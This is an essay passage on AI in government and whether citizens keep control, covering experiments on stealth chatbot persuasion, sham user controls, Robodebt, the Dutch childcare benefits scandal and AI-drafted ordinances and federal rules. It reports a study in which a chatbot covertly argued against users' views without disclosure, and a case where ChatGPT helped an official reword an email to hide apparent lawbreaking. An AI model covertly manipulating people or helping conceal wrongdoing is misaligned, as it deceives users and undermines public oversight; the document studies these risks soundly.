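AI could also leave people feeling in control by changing what they want. If a system quietly persuaded voters to like the existing rules, the rules would match their wishes, so both felt and effective control would appear intact.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested covert persuasion by chatbots with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same period, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

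The large effect of the open conversation fits other evidence. In four experiments with 6,923 people, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than world championship debaters and professional canvassers. Its advantage seemed to come from producing more information more quickly. Coached human experts could match an AI system limited to human writing speed and length. A covert persuader has to wait for the subject to come up and avoid giving itself away, so it presumably gets few chances to use this advantage.

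Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. This is only partly reassuring, because a one-point shift can decide a close election, results over eight weeks may not predict effects over ten years, and the people in the experiment already had a view that the chatbot could argue against. Many people have no view on how a permit rule should treat a loft conversion, and they might be easier to steer on that.

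We can infer very little about hidden administration from this result. A chatbot has to persuade someone to change her opinion, but an enforcement system can close the café owner's terrace at 9.20 whether or not she agrees with the rule or even thinks about it. So even if hidden persuasion were completely ineffective, hidden rules could still govern a large part of people's lives.

If anything, weak covert persuasion would make a loss of control easier to measure. People who keep their own opinions can still want something different from what the rules provide, and researchers can compare what people want with what they get.

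Knowing that AI is involved probably would not make people resist it, either. In studies described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were easier to persuade, because they saw little point in trying to change a machine's mind. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) reports an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy were equally persuasive whether the label named AI or a human expert as the writer, although most people believed the label.

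People may also assume that a machine making government decisions can't change its mind. If so, they may not bother to appeal, however powerless they feel. They would probably argue harder about their housing benefit than about when to go running, but the assumption would still put some people off. Telling people that AI made a decision could then reduce their felt control without producing the opposition that might restore effective control.

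### Controls that do little or nothing

Governments might also be able to make people feel in control quite easily. In Ellen Langer's classic 1975 experiment, some people picked their own lottery ticket and others received one. When the experimenters later asked to buy the tickets back, those who had picked their own wanted several times as much money, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Anton Kühberger and colleagues had trouble reproducing the effect in 1995, so it may depend on details of the situation.

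*The Illusion of Control*, a 2018 paper by Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues, studied a case closer to AI. People read a social media feed and were more satisfied with it when it had settings for what to show, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed didn't show what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that participants were more willing to rely on an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, so participants seemed to want some control without caring much about the amount.

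A council could apply these findings by giving each café owner a slider marked from "strict" to "flexible", which might move her closing time by three minutes or do nothing. If her closing time were otherwise the same every night, she could test whether the slider worked. But if the system sends a different instruction each evening, she can't easily tell whether a change came from the slider or the weather. Sham controls would therefore be harder to detect under personalised rules that keep changing.

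These experiments are old by the standards of AI research, and people had little to lose in them because they involved only lottery tickets, feeds and forecasts. People who want to keep their business open late might be harder to satisfy. Still, given these results, if citizens say in a future survey that they feel in control of an AI-run service, researchers should find out what the controls do before they count the answers as good news.

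### Is the loss felt only by people who know?

Claude's users knew they were using AI, so ignorance of AI can't explain why they gave a thumbs up to conversations that put their judgment at risk. The contrast with the British experiment and the polls therefore doesn't show that people feel a loss of control only when told that AI is deciding. People in the experiment and the polls were also imagining a state with power over their taxes or liberty, while Claude's users had chosen a product they could abandon.

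Choice may therefore matter as much as disclosure. A tool that people picked feels like their own, even when it does most of the deciding, while a system that a ministry picked does not. The café owner chose her compliance agent but not the rules it follows. She will feel in control if that feeling depends on choosing the agent, but not if it depends on choosing the rules, though she seldom sees them.

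People would also notice bad outcomes without being told that AI was involved. A woman whose benefit claim fails may feel as powerless as the readers of the British scenarios, and blame the officials, even if she doesn't know that AI assessed it. On the present evidence, people's sense of control would probably fall most among those who lose something or learn how the system works, and stay fairly high among those whose business goes smoothly, who could be a much larger group.

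### A study that could separate the explanations

Wuttke and colleagues call for research on people's direct experience with real systems and on how their reactions change over time. To settle the disagreement, such a study would need to vary people's real influence independently of what they know about the AI system.

A large housing company could run such an experiment. An AI system would set quiet hours, laundry times and rules for shared courtyards in several hundred apartment blocks, and residents would vote on the rules every month. In half the blocks, chosen at random, a majority vote would change the rule. In the others, the system would record the vote but continue to follow the company's targets. The company would tell residents in half the blocks in each group that AI sets the rules, and tell the rest only that "the management" does. All residents would agree beforehand to take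 part in a study in which votes might not count in some blocks, and the company would exclude anything to do with safety.

Researchers would ask residents every month how much control they felt they had, and record how often they voted, complained or organised. The competing views predict different results:

- If AI hides the loss, residents who don't know about it should feel equally in control whether or not their votes count.
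- If people resent AI as such, those who know about it should feel less in control even where every vote counts.
- If people can tell from experience whether they have influence, felt control should fall within a few months wherever votes do nothing, with or without disclosure.

The study would have to be fairly large. In the British experiment, praise for AI lowered felt control by about a quarter of a standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Real influence might matter more, or less, to residents who know about the AI than to those who don't. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 500 people in each of the four groups. In practice they would need more, because neighbours share the same rules and talk to one another. A study of that size is feasible, since Velez and colleagues included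 3,160 people in an eight-week experiment. Six months or a year would be better, so that residents have time to get used to the system or tired of it.

Some further blocks should have human managers who follow or ignore the votes in the same way. Otherwise, a fall in felt control might show only that people dislike being ignored. Researchers could also use these blocks to see whether residents take longer to notice that their votes are being ignored when the manager is a machine rather than a person.

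## When automated rules did harm, who noticed and how long did it take?

Governments have already harmed people by automating some rules badly, and the four views predict different responses. If AI hides the loss of control, people should be slow to notice the errors or should mistake them for their own. If people resent rule by machine, errors should bring that resentment into the open. If AI returns control to citizens, courts, journalists and better-argued complaints should get errors corrected. If the state stops needing its citizens, it could keep using the faulty rules even after everyone knew about them.

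Official inquiries have examined at length two cases in which automated rules did harm, one in Australia and one in the Netherlands. We can use their findings to work out how long the public took to find out about the harm, and how much longer each government took to stop it.

### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a system that the Australian government used between July 2015 and November 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned in each fortnight, and she reported her earnings every fortnight. The tax office had the total her employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt divided this total evenly among the fortnights. If the average was higher than the income she had reported, the system treated her as having under-reported and calculated a debt.

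Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a student has no job for 13 fortnights of the year and receives a benefit, then works for the other 13 at $2,000 a fortnight. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year. The system divides this by 26 and records earnings of $1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no job. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $400, she appears to have received $300 too much in each of the 13 fortnights on the benefit, or $3,900 in total. With a 10 per cent penalty, the government demands $4,290, although she reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

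Victoria Legal Aid's *Deanna Amato's robo-debt case* (2019) describes how an automated system calculated that Amato, who had received benefits while studying, owed $2,754. The welfare agency, Centrelink, sent eight letters to an address she had left, and she found out about the debt only when it took her whole tax refund of $1,709.87. After she went to court, Centrelink asked her former employer and her bank what she had earned, and concluded that it had overpaid her by $1.48.

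Income averaging works only for people with steady earnings, and few people on benefits have them. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* reports that under 3 per cent of youth payment recipients with earnings had stable incomes. The share was about 5 per cent for two other benefits.

Officials at the Department of Human Services devised Robodebt. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, agreed in February 2015 that they should develop it, and the cabinet approved it within months. The cabinet proposal did not mention averaging, and it falsely stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. A royal commission later investigated the scheme, and Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal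 Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reproduces the overview from its report.

Officials had compared tax and welfare records before, but a mismatch only led them to check the file and, if necessary, ask the employer for details. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the automated system sent 20,000 notices a week, and recipients had to prove that they did not owe the money.

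That was often impossible, because the system asked for payslips from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. Some people logged in and confirmed the annual total, which was correct, and the system then averaged it and sent them a debt. The notices did not explain the calculation. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (Murphy, 2021), the judgment approving the first settlement, describes people who felt ashamed that the government had branded them welfare cheats, and a mother whose son had killed himself after the government demanded money she says he did not owe. AAP News' *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that a minister wrote to another bereaved mother assuring her that the department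 had handled her son's case appropriately, and that the royal commission found the letter misleading.

### Five years of objections

Government lawyers objected before the scheme began. According to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Department of Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The paper Morrison signed three months later mentioned that the law would have to change, but the cabinet proposal said no legislation was necessary.

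The public noticed within four months of the system's full launch. By January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts. The royal commission considers this the point when the government should have abandoned or drastically changed the scheme. Ministers defended it instead, and it continued for almost three more years. According to the department's figures, the online system had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people by late January 2017. The final total was about 433,000, so most victims probably received their debts after the scandal was public.

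By the end of May 2017, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears complaints about government decisions, had rejected averaging as proof of a debt in about 29 cases, but this did not stop the scheme. The department corrected those people's debts and kept averaging other people's income. It did not appeal, so no higher court ruled on averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, so other victims could not cite them.

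The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, asked about the law but accepted the department's assurances. Departmental staff contributed a good deal to his April 2017 report, which said that the system calculated debts accurately from the available information. Ministers then used the report to answer journalists, academics and a critical Senate committee. In August 2018, an outside law firm sent the department a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible. The department never asked the firm to finalise it.

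Two lawsuits ended the scheme. In one, the department recalculated the applicant's debt as zero, hoping to end the case, but agreed to ask the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, for an opinion. He advised in September 2019 that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government announced on 19 November that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and conceded the other lawsuit, Amato's, the following week.

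The government then cancelled about $1.76 billion in debts and promised to refund the roughly $751 million it had collected from 381,000 people. The class action settlement that Murphy approved added $112 million. He saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had known the system was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. Two years later, the royal commission, which obtained more than 958,000 government documents, reported that officials had acted dishonestly and colluded to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

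The new evidence led to a second settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved $475 million for about 125,000 people, bringing the government's costs to more than $2.4 billion (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). In August the litigation funder went to an appeals court over the payout (Caulfield, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*, 2026). Parliament passed a bill in September to protect the payments (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026), which were to be exempt from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

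### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays working parents a benefit that covers much of the cost of childcare, and the parents pay the rest. It pays in advance and checks claims later. For years, the tax authority, which administers the benefit, interpreted the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share were entitled to no benefit for that year.

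Suppose, again with invented numbers, that childcare costs 12,000 euros a year. The benefit covers 10,800 and a mother must pay the other 1,200, but she can prove she paid only 1,000. The missing 200 euros is one sixtieth of the total cost, so a proportionate penalty would be one sixtieth of the benefit, or 180 euros. Under the all-or-nothing rule, she would have had to repay the full 10,800.

Parliament wrote the law behind this rule, the tax authority chose the harsh interpretation, and the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld it. Officials used software to help decide whom to check. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials examined those with high scores. Until 2018, one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials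 received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. Separately, when a childcare agency came under suspicion, fraud investigators stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used it, assuming that 80 per cent of them were at fault.

Parents received demands for tens of thousands of euros, often without learning why. The authority classed many of them as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders, which ruled out an ordinary repayment plan. Some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. Authorities also took more than a thousand children of affected parents into care, though it is hard to establish how often the debts were the reason.

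The parents objected first, one at a time, and mostly lost. In 2014 the tax authority stopped the benefits of several hundred families who used one agency in Eindhoven, and a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, took up their case. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had wronged these families and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see the memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in August 2017. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pursued the matter until it became a national scandal. The Council of State gave up the all-or-nothing interpretation in October 2019, five years after the Eindhoven families lost their benefits. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"),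 blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the courts. The government resigned a month later.

Palmen is now the state secretary responsible for redress. The progress letter in 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026) reports that the government has completed nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases. Many parents are still waiting for additional compensation, however. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims settles about 300 a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. The government also promised to reassess the files of all children taken into care but is not doing so for now, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen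 toeslagenaffaire* (2026). In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government in parliament about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

The number of victims is uncertain. The government has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims, but Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), citing an investigation by the newspaper NRC, reports that at least 20,000 of them were not, and that each received 30,000 euros or more. The administration had earlier wrongly assumed parents were guilty, and it seems to have overcorrected by accepting them as victims too readily. Senior officials and politicians also ignored internal warnings about this, and the mistake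 delayed help for the real victims.

### A language model and the veterans' contracts

In March 2025 Sahil Lavingia, an engineer in the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, wrote a program that used a language model to find contracts the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program gave the model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked whether the department could do without the contract. The investigative newsroom ProPublica obtained the code and reported in June 2025 that the program had marked more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable". The model had also valued about 1,100 contracts at 34 million dollars each, although some were worth only thousands. The department had cancelled at least two dozen of the marked contracts. It said that its staff had reviewed the decisions, so it is unclear how many cancellations were due to the model. Lavingia acknowledged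 mistakes.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Veterans' contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the software did | Calculated debts and demanded payment | Chose applications for checking | Marked contracts to cancel |
| What people decided | To treat average income as proof of a debt | To reclaim the whole benefit if a parent could not prove full payment | To cancel contracts |
| Start | July 2015 | By 2014 | March 2025 |
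| Warning from inside | November 2014 | March 2017 | None known before the press report |
| Widely known | January 2017 | 2018–2019 | June 2025 |
| End of the practice | November 2019 | October 2019 | Unclear |

The public learned of the error in about three months, much faster than in the Dutch case and somewhat faster than with Robodebt, counting from that scheme's full launch. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Many reporters were already watching the cost-cutting team, and the engineer was willing to talk after the team dismissed him. The people most directly affected were contractors, who notice when they lose a contract and usually have lawyers. None of these people would be watching a language model that misread applications for housing benefit.

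### Harsh for a few, invisible to the rest

Unlike Tocqueville's mild guardian, the Australian and Dutch governments took money from people who had little and treated them as criminals. The victims felt the government's power over them without having to learn how it worked. Everyone else could live as before. The Australian victims numbered about 433,000, under 2 per cent of the country's population, and the Dutch parents were a much smaller share of the Dutch population.

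Robodebt's calculation was uniform, like the rules Tocqueville described. It divided everyone's wages in the same way, but it produced false debts only for people whose earnings varied. Most voters had steady wages or no benefits, so they had no reason to notice. In the Netherlands, the all-or-nothing rule was also uniform, but whether it hurt someone depended on the risk model and the fraud team. A rule can therefore harm only a minority even though it looks uniform to the people who might defend them.

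Isolation also delayed the response, as Tocqueville would have expected. Each person received a private letter about her supposed mistake and could not tell from it that thousands of others had received one too. In Australia this changed when people began comparing their letters publicly under the name #NotMyDebt, a campaign that made the scheme notorious but did not stop it.

Elections did little to correct either failure. Australians re-elected the government in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running and more than two years after the stories appeared. In the Netherlands, the prime minister's party came first again two months after his government resigned over the scandal. Voters had many other concerns, but the results suggest that people can know about such an injustice and excuse it when it happens to someone else. The royal commission called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism"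 and said it came from both sides of politics. To that extent, the cases resemble majority tyranny as much as soft despotism, since the governments were tough on benefit fraud, as many voters wanted.

Robodebt's victims noticed the harm and resented it, but their resentment had little effect until a court was about to rule. This is a problem for the view that people would be protected from rule by AI because they would notice and resent it. Robodebt also counts against the view that AI would hide everything, because the scheme was no secret for most of the time it ran. The delay came mainly from the government, which knew about the problems and continued the scheme anyway.

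### If AI also heard the appeals

In both countries, the courts, the press, and a few legislators and officials exposed much of the harm. Tocqueville had named the courts and the press as remedies for soft despotism. AI could replace some of these people and weaken others.

The tribunal members would be the easiest to replace with AI, because they decided many similar cases on paper. An AI reviewer might well have done better than the Ombudsman. The Australian law refers to fortnightly income, and a current language model given the text would probably have detected that an annual average is different. It could have flagged this in every appeal on the same day. But if the department had configured it to follow departmental legal guidance, it would have applied a 2017 opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort". In any case, the human members had already reached the right answer about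 29 times, and the department ignored their reasoning.

Fast automated appeals could have prolonged the scheme. The department habitually corrected the debts of people who fought hard enough, but kept the rule. With AI, it could have done this for every complainant within minutes, at almost no cost. Few people would then have gone to court, and those who never complained, because they had moved house or felt ashamed, would have gone on paying. Amato's lawyers obtained a ruling on averaging even though Centrelink had by then reduced her debt to $1.48.

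Human reviewers can also use what they learn outside the tribunal. Terry Carney, a law professor who had sat on the Australian tribunal, published an article making the legal case against averaging. Another tribunal member relied on it in 2018, and together these prompted the department to seek the outside opinion that it then left in draft. An automated tribunal would have no former members to write articles, but it could publish all its decisions. Publishing them all would have let anyone see the pattern by early 2017. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing significant tribunal decisions of this kind. It also recommended a clear path for people to seek review of automated decisions, access to the underlying algorithms for independent experts, and a body to audit them.

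Officials' warnings failed at the time, but inquiries later learned from the 2014 legal advice and Palmen's memo what each government had known. If AI prepared the legal advice, its records could serve the same purpose, provided someone had told it to write down its doubts and nobody could delete the records. There would still be journalists and legislators, but they depend on such documents, on officials who talk and on victims who realise the mistake is not theirs.

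The remaining check is the higher courts. Robodebt ended when the government faced a ruling that would bind it in every case. Human judges are no guarantee, since the Council of State upheld the Dutch rule for years, but it could also reverse its position and require the tax authority to comply. If AI handled the early appeals, it would matter a great deal whether people could still challenge the rule itself, and not just their own debt, in a court the agency did not control.

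### The failures nobody found

These cases are weak evidence about AI that writes or interprets rules. Robodebt's central calculation was a division, and lawyers produced the harshest Dutch rule. In both countries, people chose the policy and defended it, so a critic could reasonably call these failures of human government that software made faster and larger. Coglianese might add that a system built to follow the statute exactly would have protected the victims from their own officials. But journalists who understood the averaging could explain it in a sentence. They would find it much harder to explain why a model had refused a thousand people, each for a slightly different reason.

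A bigger problem is that we only know about the failures that somebody noticed. Robodebt was enormous and crude, and it took money from people who could remember what they had earned. A system that wrongly cut each payment by four dollars, or moved some families to the back of a queue without telling them, might never cause a scandal. So we can't infer from the delays in the known cases how long a typical failure lasts.

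Australian officials made a less conspicuous error. When a payslip did not match the fortnight for which someone was reporting, they spread the earnings evenly across the days the payslip covered. This practice, called income apportionment, was also unlawful. It lasted from at least 2003 until 2020, about four times as long as Robodebt, partly because the amounts were usually smaller and could be wrong in either direction. The Ombudsman reported on it only in 2023, after Robodebt had drawn attention to how the agency calculated income.

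Governments could look for such errors without waiting for complaints. Suppose an agency picked 1,000 automated decisions at random each year and had independent reviewers redo them from the original documents, without seeing the system's answer. If they found 20 errors, the true error rate would probably be between 1 and 3 per cent. If only five of those 20 people had complained, the agency would have a rough idea of how much harm goes unnoticed. But the reviewers would also need to be free to question the rule itself. In the Netherlands, reviewers who accepted the all-or-nothing rule would have agreed that the mother who could not account for 200 euros owed 10,800.

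## When AI drafts the rules, do officials still decide?

Reviewers who take a bad rule as given can only confirm the results it produces. The officials and ministers who approve a new rule have more freedom, because they can change the draft, send it back or refuse to sign. Coglianese and others who expect AI to make agencies more obedient to the legislature rely on people to set the system's aims and check its work. On that view, human sign-off, an official's formal approval of what an AI system prepared, leaves effective control with elected people. Kulveit and colleagues expect ministers to keep signing after they have stopped deciding, in which case the signature would help voters feel in control without giving them any control.

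### Two city ordinances

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre, used a 49-word prompt to ask ChatGPT for a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the result without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and they passed it unanimously. He revealed this only after the law had taken effect, saying the council might otherwise have rejected it just because AI wrote it.

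The secrecy was rude, but it probably took little control away from the council, since anyone can read a short law about water meters and decide whether it is a good idea. A long technical ordinance is a harder test of whether officials still decide, and there is an example from Kingsland, a city of about 20,000 people in the US state of Georgia.

Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* describes how Lee Spell, the city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, used ChatGPT to draft rules for data centres. Spell heard in late 2025 that a data centre might come to the city, which had no building standards for one. He found regulations that another Georgia county had proposed and told ChatGPT to rewrite them for Kingsland. ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute and went on to write and edit most of the ordinance, including its standards for water and noise. Before the vote in March 2026, a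 council member said he didn't know who had put the ordinance together but that it was "really good work". The council passed it 3-0.

Two months later, the city proposed suspending the ordinance. According to News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026), staff had decided that it needed more work, including on how it fitted the city's zoning regulations. They also questioned whether the city had skipped steps before adopting it, and the city manager apologised for an "unintentional procedural oversight". The council was due to vote on 11 May on a 90-day suspension, during which staff would hear from residents and stop processing data centre applications.

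ChatGPT was not necessarily to blame for the poor fit with local zoning. Small towns copied one another's ordinances long before chatbots, and a hurried lawyer could have made the same mistake. Mila Gascó-Hernández, who studies local governments' use of AI, told Transformer, though, that she sees public employees use ChatGPT's output without reading it or adapting it to local conditions. The city was responsible for the procedural steps whoever wrote the text. The episode is better evidence about the vote, because three elected people approved a document that their own staff soon found unready, and at least one of the three did not know who had written it.

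Residents learned of ChatGPT's role only because the journalist Steven Hsieh filed public records requests. Spell gave him 1,974 chat sessions from almost three years. In one, Spell asked for help rewording an email "without sound like we broke the law". ChatGPT was therefore helping to write what the city told people about its conduct, as well as the city's rules.

### Drafting inside a federal agency

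The US Department of Transportation writes rules on matters such as aircraft safety, gas pipelines and freight trains that carry toxic chemicals. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the department planned to draft its rules with a version of Google's Gemini. At a demonstration for more than 100 employees, one of them recalled, the presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. He took a topic from the audience and typed in a few keywords, and Gemini produced what looked like a formal proposal for a new rule. One employee noticed that it seemed to lack the text that would have become law.

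The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to notes of a meeting. One employee concluded that the staff's job would be "to proofread this machine product". Ascher (2026) points out in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* that legal and policy experts usually do the work the department hoped to hand over to AI. The department had lost more than 100 of its lawyers since January 2025.

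Staff told ProPublica they worried about errors that could get people killed. Models have improved a lot since then, so this worry may fade faster than the worry about control. Officials have less reason to read a draft closely if the last fifty were fine.

When ProPublica's report came out, the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule but had not yet published the rule. Two senior technology officials in the administration doubted that the department was leading a wider effort, and one called the claim "a marketing thing". But the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* says that several other agencies are now using or testing AI in rulemaking, particularly to handle public comments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, for example, analyses comments with a generative AI tool.

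That use matters for control because American agencies generally have to invite comments on a proposed rule and respond to the important ones. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, lists other steps where agencies could use AI, from choosing subjects for new rules to drafting replies to the public. An official could one day sign an AI-drafted rule after reading only summaries of the draft and the public's objections.

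Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, says it is "no longer hypothetical" that federal agencies use AI to write regulations. She writes in an abstract published by Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026) that agencies do not acknowledge using it in specific rules and that readers may not detect it. Anyone who wants to challenge a rule over improper use of AI must first find out that the agency used it. American courts also presume that officials did their work properly until someone produces evidence otherwise. Rodriguez (2025) reported in *Feds' Use Of AI In Permitting, Rulemaking Raises Concerns* that lawyers who deal with environmental agencies had already found it hard to learn how and when those agencies used AI.

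### Governments that advertise it

From the start, the United Arab Emirates was public about its plans to use AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 its cabinet approved what the Dubai Media Office called the government's first "integrated regulatory intelligence ecosystem" (*Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*). The radio station Dubai Eye 103.8 reported that the government hoped to cut the time it takes to make laws by up to 70 per cent and had created an office under the cabinet's secretariat to run the project. The government has since published a white paper on it. Its legislation website, UAE Legislation, names the consultancy PwC as strategic partner in designing a system that links laws to their outcomes and to public services.

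The Emirates have no elected body that can make laws. If human sign-off works perfectly there, it will keep the rulers in control. The project can therefore show whether officials can direct such a system, but not whether voters can.

Albania, which has elections, loudly advertised its AI by making the AI figure Diella a minister. According to the Tirana Times, the president's decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for Diella, so voters can remove the person who answers for what it does. Diella had done little by the time the excitement faded. DW described it as a smiling avatar that gave simple answers to users of the government's online portal.

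IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government still had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. By then, prosecutors were accusing senior officials at the agency that built Diella of taking bribes and rigging tenders for a criminal group. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders, so the headline of Pérez (2026), *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, goes too far in describing the minister itself as "wrapped up" in the plot. The case does show that whoever controls the builders of such a system could corrupt it, even if the system itself cannot take bribes.

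In November, Rama told a forum in Paris that he wanted procurement to run entirely on AI (24 Orë's *IA do të jetë ndryshim loje”, Rama nga Parisi*). A week later he presented a new central purchasing system, and the headline of Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* said everything would go through Diella. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, says technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. These statements could all be true if a person approves whatever the AI recommends, but an Albanian who read them would not know who was going to choose the winning bid.

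| Case | Work given to AI | Who approves | What the public heard | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porto Alegre | Drafting a short ordinance | City council | Nothing until it took effect | In effect from November 2023 |
| Kingsland | Drafting most of an ordinance on data centres | City council | Nothing until a records request | City proposed a 90-day suspension in May 2026 |
| US Department of Transportation | Drafting federal rules | Officials and White House reviewers | Nothing until a press report | One aviation rule drafted by January 2026; agencies do not say which rules involved AI |
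| United Arab Emirates | Helping to make laws and track their effects | Cabinet | Official announcements | White paper published |
| Albania | Answering queries, later helping with tenders | Prime minister responsible | A publicity campaign | New purchasing system presented in November 2026 |

### Why most drafting will probably be quiet

In these cases, the least visible AI had the most influence over the rules. ChatGPT wrote parts of Kingsland's city code without anyone outside the office knowing, while Diella, which had a costume and a seat in the cabinet, answered simple questions. Five cases are too few to show that this is generally true, but there are reasons to expect the pattern to continue.

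An official gains very little by disclosing that she used a chatbot to draft a rule. She loses some of the credit if the rule is good and looks lazy if it is bad. Few laws require her to disclose it. A politician who wants to look modern or honest has a reason to advertise AI. But advertising it also invites questions about who controls the system, as Rama discovered, and that gives the politician a reason to keep its real powers small.

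Officials can also start using AI quietly, without a decision from above. Transformer reports that more than 40 per cent of American public employees used AI tools at work in 2025, up from 28 per cent in the second quarter of 2024. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chats that had helped to produce laws. Some refused, citing legal privilege, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots. Only Kingsland sent everything. Spell may therefore be unusual mainly in his openness, but he may also use AI more than most officials, and nobody can tell which until more local governments reply.

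So agency drafting is likely to become the usual pattern, less secret than Porto Alegre's case and less public than Albania's. Nobody lies about it, and a determined journalist can sometimes find it, but nothing in the published rule shows that AI helped draft it. A disclosure law would help only if it made officials say what the AI did. Otherwise every rule would soon carry the same sentence about AI assistance, and readers would learn to skip it.

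### Do officials correct the machine?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee these systems and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. They often follow bad advice, and when they override a system, they are frequently wrong. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because the promise of human oversight leads the public to accept faulty systems and gives agencies an official to blame. He proposed requiring agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it.

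Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc's *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) gives a more favourable picture. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of each teacher's performance, which some were told came from an algorithm and others from a human expert. The first two studies, with 605 and 904 people, did not find that participants deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert, even when other information contradicted the prediction. A third study, with 1,345 Dutch civil servants, found the same.

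In the second study, people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's group, but the civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal had recently made officials alert to discrimination. If they are right, a public scandal can improve oversight for a while. But the main finding is only that civil servants treat a machine roughly as they treat an expert. Ministers have long deferred to experts, so this doesn't show that civil servants are good at resisting advice.

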